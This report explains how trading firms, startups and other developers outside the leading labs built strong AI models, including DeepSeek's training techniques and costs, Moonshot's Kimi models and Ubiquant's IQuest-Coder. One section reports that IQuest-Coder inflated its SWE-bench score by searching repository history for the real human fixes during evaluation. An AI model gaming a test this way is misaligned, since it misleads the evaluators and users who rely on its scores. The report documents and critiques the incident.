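# Strong AI models from unexpected developers: trading firms, startups, universities and state institutes

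## Who was expected to build the strongest AI, and what counts as a surprise?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. Such models hold conversations, write code, solve mathematical problems and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Older models drop out of the category as better ones appear. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) bases its proposals for regulating computing providers on the British government's definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

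Governments and forecasters have mostly built their safety rules, testing agreements and predictions around a handful of well-known companies, because they expected few others to reach the frontier. Some others have come close, including DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, a young Beijing company that released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### How developers make a frontier model

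Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers set these numbers in stages. They first collect text, images and other material, mostly from the internet, and then remove duplicates and harmful content.

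Next comes pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, it usually tries to predict the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and uses more compute (computing power) and data than any other. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to use it for a given purpose.

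Post-training is further training of the base model to add skills or change its behavior. Developers may show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Reinforcement learning is especially effective in mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answers. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a lot of skilled labor, since people must prepare examples, design tasks and test the results. Artificially generated data has begun to reduce that labor.

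Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. An organization that cannot afford pre-training may therefore be able to compete by improving a base model that someone else has published. It may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads existing capabilities but does not by itself advance the frontier, because it always requires a stronger model to copy from.

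*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines frontier developers to include both those who train models from scratch and those who significantly extend an existing frontier model. They can extend it through further training or by adding features around the model, such as access to software tools.

### Why observers expected only a few companies

Training from scratch is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites Stanford University estimates that computing alone cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Competition for skilled people is also intense. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate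 AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites Meta's hiring of one person from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for regulators to approve frontier models, expected one model to cost perhaps $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. It argued that an industry with many firms could not survive at those prices, and so treated the difficulty of overseeing many developers as a shallow problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found that only a handful of companies had enough compute, energy, capital and expertise, but left open whether this would last. A forum post, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), predicted that only Google and OpenAI would clearly have enough compute for the training systems of 2026.

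The post was about compute, which has been only a loose guide to the quality of models. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, but not Google, had the three highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips (a standard Nvidia processor), out of perhaps 16 million worldwide. Much of the compute outside these five developers served other purposes, such as cloud computing and selecting advertisements, so newcomers could not simply take it. But the argument from scarcity depended on how much compute a strong model needs, which was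 less certain than the projections implied.

### The leading labs

Western policymakers and forecasters usually treat five companies as the frontier of AI: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. In this report, "leading labs" means these five companies, and "outside developer" means any other organization that builds strong models.

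The list is a convention. FutureSearch, in a forecast of which lab would lead at the end of 2026, ranked the compute of these five and no others. Epoch AI (2026) also began its public estimates of developers' compute with the same five, but noted that the leading Chinese developers would in principle qualify as frontier developers too. Other lists differ more sharply:

- Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, a study for the investment data company PitchBook, does use the phrase "Frontier Five", but for Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. Google and Meta are missing, presumably because PitchBook was comparing private companies.
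- Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a Washington think tank, names seven models. Five come from the leading labs, one from the French company Mistral and one from DeepSeek.
- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on safety practices. It places xAI seventh and the other leading labs in the top four, which leaves fifth and sixth place to companies outside the usual five.

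A looser definition makes the field look far more crowded. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. It also calculates a concentration index of about 490 for the developers, the same as for an industry of roughly twenty equal-sized firms. Five equal-sized firms would have an index of 2,000. The count includes many models that were well short of the best, so it is a poor guide to who leads.

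The group of leading labs has also changed. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates DeepMind to 2010 and OpenAI to 2015, but Anthropic and xAI to between 2021 and 2023, the same period that produced Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Two of today's leading labs were therefore startups very recently. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Meta and xAI in August as returning to contention, though an investor told the outlet that neither had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. A month earlier, Kimi K3 had ranked third on that index, which put an outside developer above three of the five leading labs.

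### Three gaps that make a surprise

A capability surprise is a model much stronger than informed observers expected from its developer at the time. Accounts of such events often fail to separate three different comparisons.

The *expectation gap* between a model and what people expected of its developer depends on who was watching. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, said that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong" (Gordon, 2025, *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*). But Gordon also reports that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites officials who said that Chinese and Japanese models had closed in on the American leaders faster than even intelligence agencies anticipated.

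The *frontier gap* is how far a model is behind the best model of the day. A university could build a much better model than anyone expected from a university and still have a large frontier gap. Forecasters would learn something about universities from such a model, but it would not change what the most capable AI in the world can do.

The *cost gap* is the difference between what a model cost and what observers thought it would have to cost. It is the hardest of the three gaps to measure, because "cost" can mean the cost of the final training run, the cost of the whole research program or the price users pay. The widely repeated figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's base model excluded earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about the company's claims.

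A model can score high on one gap and low on another, as three cases from Taboga's comparison illustrate:

- DeepSeek R1 was broadly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and its output cost $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of text) against $60 for o1-preview. It was close to the frontier and its cost gap was very large.
- Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier, but running the Intelligence Index tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cost gap was small.
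- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost about a fifth as much to test as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored some five points below the best closed model. It was cheap and further behind.

Investors appear to have reacted to these differences. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent around the R1 release, which fits a fear that AI would need fewer chips. Around the Kimi K3 release, Nvidia fell 4.6 percent, while Z.ai, a direct competitor of Moonshot, fell 35 percent. Taboga treats the pattern as descriptive because company earnings and, in 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices on those days. Still, a forecaster who recorded both releases only as a "Chinese surprise" would have lost the information that mattered most to chipmakers.

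### Four kinds of outside developer

Trading firms use mathematical models to invest, and a few have moved into AI research with their own money. The main example is DeepSeek, whose parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, financed it without venture capital.

Startups, such as Moonshot, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI, are young companies that usually depend on outside investors. Sakana took an unusual approach with its Fugu Ultra system, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes as using the American labs' models as interchangeable parts. This approach, called orchestration, routes parts of a task to several models and combines their work.

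Universities have researchers and, in some countries, access to public supercomputers, but rarely the budget for a very large training run. State institutes are research bodies that a government funds directly. One in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, builds the Falcon models.

Some developers fit two of these descriptions. DeepSeek operates much like a startup, but a trading firm funds it. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Tsinghua University researchers founded Z.ai in 2019. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Two Swiss federal universities developed the model Apertus with the national supercomputing center, so it is both an academic and a state project.

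Large technology groups such as Alibaba and Tencent are outside developers too, but they are not trading firms, startups, universities or state institutes. They already have the money, data centers and engineers traditionally thought necessary to build strong AI. A strong model from Alibaba may correct an observer's view of China but do little to weaken the belief that only rich companies can build one.

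### Open weights

Many outside developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, though the developer may keep the training data and program code private. Most of the leading labs' best models are closed, meaning that users send requests to the company's servers without receiving the weights.

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can add a filter, block an account or withdraw the model. It can also restrict access from the start, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their models most capable of cyberattacks, according to Third Way. Publishing the weights removes these options. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that users can more easily remove its safeguards, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring. The developer can publish a safer version later,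 but copies of the earlier one remain in circulation. If testers underestimated the model, they find out too late to prevent its spread.

Not everyone who has a model's weights can make equal use of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer to run, and even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity. In practice, only organizations that own or can rent many chips can run the largest models, though no developer controls that group. There is sometimes also a short interval for checks before the weights are released. Moonshot announced and served Kimi K3 first and scheduled the release of its weights for later, which is called staged release.

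### The position at the end of 2026

The strongest public models still come from the leading labs, which also have more capable unreleased systems. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap at six to seven months on tests of cyber capabilities, as of October. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best American ones in December 2024, a month before R1 caught investors' attention.

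Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. An observer would therefore still have reason to watch mainly the American companies if judging developers by revenue, but not if judging them by activity on OpenRouter.

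## How did trading firms come to build strong models?

Two Chinese trading firms have built AI models that came close to those of the leading labs, at least on published tests. The hedge fund High-Flyer created DeepSeek. Its competitor Ubiquant released a family of programming models, IQuest-Coder-V1, on January 1, 2026. Both are quantitative funds, or quants, which use computer models to choose most of their trades.

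### From trading shares to training language models

Some quant funds train neural networks on past prices, trading volumes and other data to predict how thousands of shares will move over the next hours or days. Other software turns the predictions into orders. The work requires large data sets, constant experiments and fast chips. The chips that suit it are graphics processing units (GPUs), which AI companies also use to train language models.

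High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and says he started in the business around 2008. The fund dates from 2015, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. It was the first Chinese quant fund to raise more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), though it later shrank to around $8 billion. Its research branch, Fire-Flyer, built supercomputers to analyze financial data and acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

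High-Flyer had already bought a cluster of A100 chips for another purpose when the US government began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and Chinese companies that then decided to build a large language model could no longer legally order A100s.

Liang made the fund's AI team an independent company, DeepSeek, in May 2023, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). DeepSeek released its first general-purpose open model that November. High-Flyer paid for the work. Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr that he could not have found a commercial reason for it, because basic research earns so little. In a second interview, in 2024, he said he had no plans to raise money: "The problem we are facing has never been funding". He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

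DeepSeek hired mostly new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Many had published in good journals but had never worked in industry. Liang said that staff could use the company's chips without approval and formed teams around ideas instead of waiting for assignments. One of the company's best-known techniques, the compressed memory described below, began as a young researcher's idea, which a team spent months getting to work. These accounts come mainly from Liang, who had a reason to make the company appeal to recruits, but outsiders can check the results because DeepSeek published its methods in detail.

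### How DeepSeek used less computing

In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. They therefore needed about four times as much computing in total, and they also faced a shortage of chips. DeepSeek set out to reduce the extra computing it needed with V2, released in May 2024, and V3, released that December.

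The largest saving came from a design called *mixture of experts*. An ordinary network uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits most of each layer into many smaller networks, the experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a typical layer has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one that is always active. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, on each token. It can therefore store as much information as a very large model while doing about as much computation per token as a far smaller one.

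Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest poorly trained and the chips that hold them idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but the penalty also interfered with the model's learning. V3 instead adds a small bias to the score the router uses to choose each expert, and adjusts that bias during training so that overloaded experts receive fewer tokens.

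The second technique, *multi-head latent attention*, saves memory. To produce a new token, a language model has to relate it to all the earlier ones. It avoids repeating work by storing two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. In a long conversation, this store takes up much of a chip's memory and limits how many users the chip can serve. DeepSeek's method stores one compressed list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while standard attention with the same dimensions would store 32,768.

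These savings let DeepSeek offer V2 for about 1 yuan per million input tokens, roughly one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price. ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies soon cut their own prices.

V3 added *low-precision training*. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each number when training a network. V3 used 8 bits for most of the heavy multiplication, which halves the memory those numbers need and lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so fitting one unusually large number into that range can cause smaller numbers to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit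 version's.

The A100 has no hardware for this 8-bit format. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a newer chip that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The US government blocked H800 sales to China in October 2023. DeepSeek got started with A100s, but V3 depended on chips it obtained after the controls began. Its engineers made up for the H800's slow connections by writing software that moved data between chips while they were calculating.

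Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told WIRED that many of these ideas were not new and that the achievement was combining them successfully. Mixture of experts, for example, was already well established. DeepSeek's advantage seems to have come mostly from engineering, in getting several known but awkward techniques, and one or two new ones, to work together on a large cluster.

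### How R1 learned to reason

V3 was a strong general model, but R1, released in January 2025, made DeepSeek famous. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek produced it by further training V3's base model, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or runs code against tests.

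The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in February 2024 in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16 per question.
2. A program gives each answer a score, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
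4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If rᵢ is the score of answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives these values:

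| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, as does a rare failure on an easy one. If all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, the advantage is in practice zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. This is one reason the method needs a capable base model, which must sometimes find the right answer before training can reinforce it.

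The full objective, which training tries to maximize, also limits how far the model can move in one step:

J = average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing answer i, divided by that of the version that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a chosen distance, ε, of 1. With ε at 0.2, for example, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08, however much more likely it becomes. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

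The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how good each answer is. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which spares a developer short of chips the considerable computation and memory needed to train and store a second network.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to the V3 base model without any worked examples of reasoning. According to the R1 paper, this experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training. Its answers grew longer and it began to go back and check its own steps, but the answers mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, trained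 again on those and about 200,000 others, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The V3 report says that training took 2.788 million H800 hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

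The number of hours is plausible. Pre-training on 2,048 chips would have taken about 54 days, and WIRED cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that V3 needed a tenth of the computing power of Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips for the largest version of that model. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, compared with the estimate of $170 million that Taboga cites. Comparing $170 million with $5.6 million therefore exaggerated DeepSeek's advantage about threefold, because the two figures were calculated differently.

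The $5.6 million excludes salaries, data, failed runs and the purchase of the chips, as well as the earlier research and experiments. It also excludes R1. DeepSeek did not give a figure for R1 until September 2025, when it reported in a *Nature* paper that the training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same hourly price. That sum covered only the additional training of a base model that had already cost millions, though some news outlets then ran headlines saying that DeepSeek had built R1 for under $300,000.

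Critics produced much larger numbers:

- Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis guessed in late 2024 that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the same month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In Amodei's view V3 was roughly as cheap as one should expect, given how quickly training costs were falling across the industry.

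These estimates do not contradict the $5.6 million figure, because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted everything that High-Flyer and DeepSeek owned, including chips for trading, research and serving users. It had to infer purchases that neither company has disclosed, and Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. Still, the larger totals are the better guide to what a newcomer would need, because a company with $6 million could perhaps have rented the chips for V3's final run but would not have known how to design that run.

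V3's low cost may also have depended in part on answers from other companies' more expensive models. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI models, but denied adding such material deliberately.

### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek has continued to release cheap models with open weights. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters that can process images and up to a million tokens at once. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that its off-peak price is $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.15 per million input tokens, falling to $0.003 for input that the system has already processed and stored. An AI agent working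 on a program may read the same 100,000 tokens of code 200 times, which would cost $3 without the discount for stored input and about 6 cents with it. DeepSeek's prices still depend heavily on compressing the model's memory, a problem it worked on in V2 two years earlier.

Early outside tests suggested to Franzen that V4.1-Flash was exceptional more for its price than for its ability. DeepSeek released an update on October 17 that it described as faster and less wordy, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* judged that the update had brought the small model closer to the frontier. Later that month, the names of three V5 models appeared in DeepSeek's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository*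 (2026).

The company's finances have changed far more than its products. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang personally put in a controlling share, and that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside backers. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that the goal was still artificial general intelligence.

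A second round brought in 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) by the end of October, more than High-Flyer had under management at its peak. The details come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays an American press report. Nearly 30 investors took part. State-owned investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied 27 percent, up from 2 percent in the first round. The Chinese chipmakers CXMT and SMIC also invested. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or roughly $92 billion. DeepSeek had not announced the details itself, but company registration records in November confirmed several of the investors' names, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

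DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target partway through the second round because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed. Liang said in 2024 that money was not the problem, but by 2026 the trading profits that had launched DeepSeek were apparently no longer enough. The company had come to resemble a very well-funded startup with a growing number of state shareholders.

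### Ubiquant and IQuest-Coder

Ubiquant says it was founded in 2012, managed about 80 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and employed more than 60 people with doctorates. By 2021 it was recruiting much as DeepSeek later would. Fortune (2021) reported that the fund, which had an office near Tsinghua University, tested applicants on coding and statistics, read their academic papers, and had hired only about ten new graduates in the previous year.

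In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, Ubiquant's researchers co-wrote *Logic-RL*, a paper that Caixin describes as a reproduction of R1. The paper reproduced only the training method, on a small scale. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an existing open model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 computer-generated logic puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The model also improved on mathematics competitions that were not part of its training. The result supported DeepSeek's claim that checkable problems can teach general habits of reasoning, and it showed that a second trading firm had people who could do such work.

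IQuest-Coder-V1 was far more ambitious. IQuestLab, Ubiquant's AI research division, trained models with 7, 14 and 40 billion parameters and published their weights. In *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a "multi-million GPU-hour training effort", which would be in the same range as V3's 2.788 million hours, although they do not name the chip in that passage. They also generated some of the training data with leading models from other developers and filtered it with automated checks.

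IQuestLab's main idea was *code-flow* training, which was meant to teach the model how software changes. Most programming models learn from finished files, but a programmer's work consists largely of changing existing code. Large software projects keep a record of every change, or commit. IQuestLab turned these records into sets of three items: the code at one moment, the changes programmers then made, and the resulting code. It chose starting points between 40 and 80 percent of the way through a project's history, when the code is fairly stable but still developing.

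Yang and colleagues report that, in their own experiments, training on such sequences taught planning better than training on finished files did. A review on a technical blog, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), points out that no independent study had measured the benefit.

Loop, a version of the 40-billion-parameter model, passes each text through the same layers twice, which gives it more computation per token without adding parameters. This version achieved the score that attracted attention.

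### How 81.4 percent became 76.2

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and a copy of the project as it stood at the time. It must write a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the model has not seen. IQuestLab first announced a score of 81.4 percent, above the 80.9 percent its technical report lists for Claude Opus 4.5, then among the best programming models. IQuest-Coder was also small enough to run on a single data-center chip.

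Outside programmers found the flaw within days. IQuestLab had published complete records of the model's attempts, and in some of them the model had searched the project's stored history and found the real fix. IQuestLab's copies of the projects still contained later commits, including the human programmers' fixes. According to aicybr, the cause was an outdated version of the test environment. The benchmark's maintainers had already corrected the fault in newer versions. Other testers also guard against it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes all history after the date of the problem and cuts off network access.

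IQuestLab then reran the test in the corrected environment and obtained 76.2 percent, aicybr reports. IQuestLab has replaced the earlier figure with this one on its project page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, which also supplies the evaluation software and the records of the attempts. The technical report gives 76.2 percent too. Neither document mentions that there had been a problem.

On 500 tasks, the two scores correspond to 407 and 381 solved, a difference of 26. This net change does not measure how often the model copied a fix, because the model may have looked up some answers and later solved the same problems without them. Scores also vary a little from one run to the next.

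After the correction, IQuest-Coder no longer ranked above Claude Opus 4.5. Its score of 76.2 percent was level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just below GPT-5.1, which is still remarkable for a model of its size. Only the Loop version scored that high, and the standard 40-billion-parameter model solved 70.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer tasks on a computer's command line, the Loop version scored 33.0 percent, compared with 59.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46.4 for DeepSeek's V3.2. IQuestLab describes the models as research prototypes that are limited on long tasks. Ubiquant had therefore built a strong specialized model, while DeepSeek had a general-purpose model near the frontier.

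The mistake looks honest, since a developer who meant to cheat would probably not have published the evidence. It does suggest inexperience with AI testing, and nobody at IQuestLab seems to have read enough of the model's attempts to notice what it was doing. This is a little surprising for a trading firm, because quants routinely worry about future information leaking into their tests. If a test accidentally includes later prices, a trading strategy will look much better than it performs with real money.

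### Why trading firms?

Access to chips is the most obvious reason. Quant funds had a profitable use for large GPU clusters before language models became popular, so they did not need to persuade anyone to finance hardware for an uncertain AI project. They also employ engineers who are good at making that hardware run faster, because small delays and inefficiencies cost a trading firm money. The techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 required the same skill.

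The source of the money also mattered. Caixin reports that Chinese venture capital and private equity investors prefer straightforward business models and avoid risky AI research, and that quant funds unintentionally filled the gap. A fund's founder can spend its profits freely and does not have to show investors a product every year.

A manager that charged 1 percent of assets and 20 percent of gains, a common arrangement in the industry, would earn about $240 million in a year when an $8 billion fund rose by 10 percent. That would pay for dozens of training runs on the scale of V3, but it would take more than six years to cover the $1.6 billion that SemiAnalysis estimated for servers. On these assumptions, a quant fund can afford to start a serious AI lab but may struggle to keep it at the frontier, which fits DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money in 2026. Funds now have more to spend,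 however. According to Hedgeweek, assets in China's quant sector more than doubled in a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, and Ubiquant raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in under two hours.

Trading firms have good reason to hide their methods, and they do not need publicity to attract software customers. This probably helped High-Flyer build up its chips and staff without much notice. But DeepSeek published its models and papers from the beginning, so secrecy cannot explain why so many people overlooked it after 2023.

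These conditions make it easier for a trading firm to build a strong model, but they do not make it likely. Many Chinese quant funds had similar advantages, but Caixin names only High-Flyer and Ubiquant as working on the expensive pre-training of language models. Others chose narrower projects. Renaissance Era has applied AI to biomedical research, and the founder of Baiont Quant, a $4 billion fund, is developing an operating system for AI agents, according to Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*. Liang's personal interest in general AI may have mattered as much as anything the funds had in common.

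Trading firms outside China also have the means to build strong models. XTX Markets in London says it has more than 25,000 GPUs, over twice High-Flyer's original stock, which it uses to forecast prices. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reports that quant firms are spending more on academic research and on their own AI laboratories. WIRED compared High-Flyer's decision to the American trading firm Jane Street turning itself into an AI startup. Jane Street instead bought shares in Anthropic.

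That option may explain part of the difference. In the United States, a trading firm that wants to profit from general AI can invest in a leading lab, and a researcher who wants to build it can join one or raise venture capital. Liang had fewer alternatives in 2023. However, a trading firm does not have to publish its models, and it may gain more from using a good one privately. DeepSeek and IQuest-Coder are known because their developers released them, so public releases are a poor guide to how many trading firms, in China or elsewhere, have trained strong models.

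## How did small startups get close to the leading labs?

High-Flyer could pay for DeepSeek's first models with its trading profits. A startup has no such income, so it must persuade investors to pay for a large model or find a way to compete without training a new one. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, raised enough to train some of the largest open models in the world. Z.ai, the Tsinghua University spin-off also known as Zhipu, greatly improved an existing model in about two months by training it further. Sakana AI, in Japan, sells a system that passes much of its work to other companies' models.

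Anthropic and the White House have attributed the Chinese companies' progress to training their models on the answers of American ones.

### Moonshot AI: a very large model of its own

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model, the design DeepSeek used for V3, with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion work on any one token. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, in arithmetic operations, by multiplying the active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six:

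6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations by the same rule. If Moonshot used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, K2's pre-training would have cost about $5 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. This estimate, like DeepSeek's own, leaves out staff, experiments and failed runs.

Instability during training would have raised the cost of the run. Moonshot used a training algorithm called Muon, which helps a model learn more from each token than the usual algorithm does but can make large models unstable. The network scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, in a step called attention. With Muon, some of these scores grew out of control. Moonshot fixed this with QK-clip, which tracks the largest score, S. If S passes a limit, τ, QK-clip multiplies the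 weights that produce queries and those that produce keys by √(τ/S) each. For example, with a limit of 100 and a score of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half and the score falls to 100. The Kimi Team reports that the whole run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can force a developer to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work.

By spring 2026, Moonshot was no longer a small company in financial terms. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) put its valuation at $18 billion and the combined total of its latest two funding rounds at more than $1.2 billion. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

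Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest earlier Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot estimates in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

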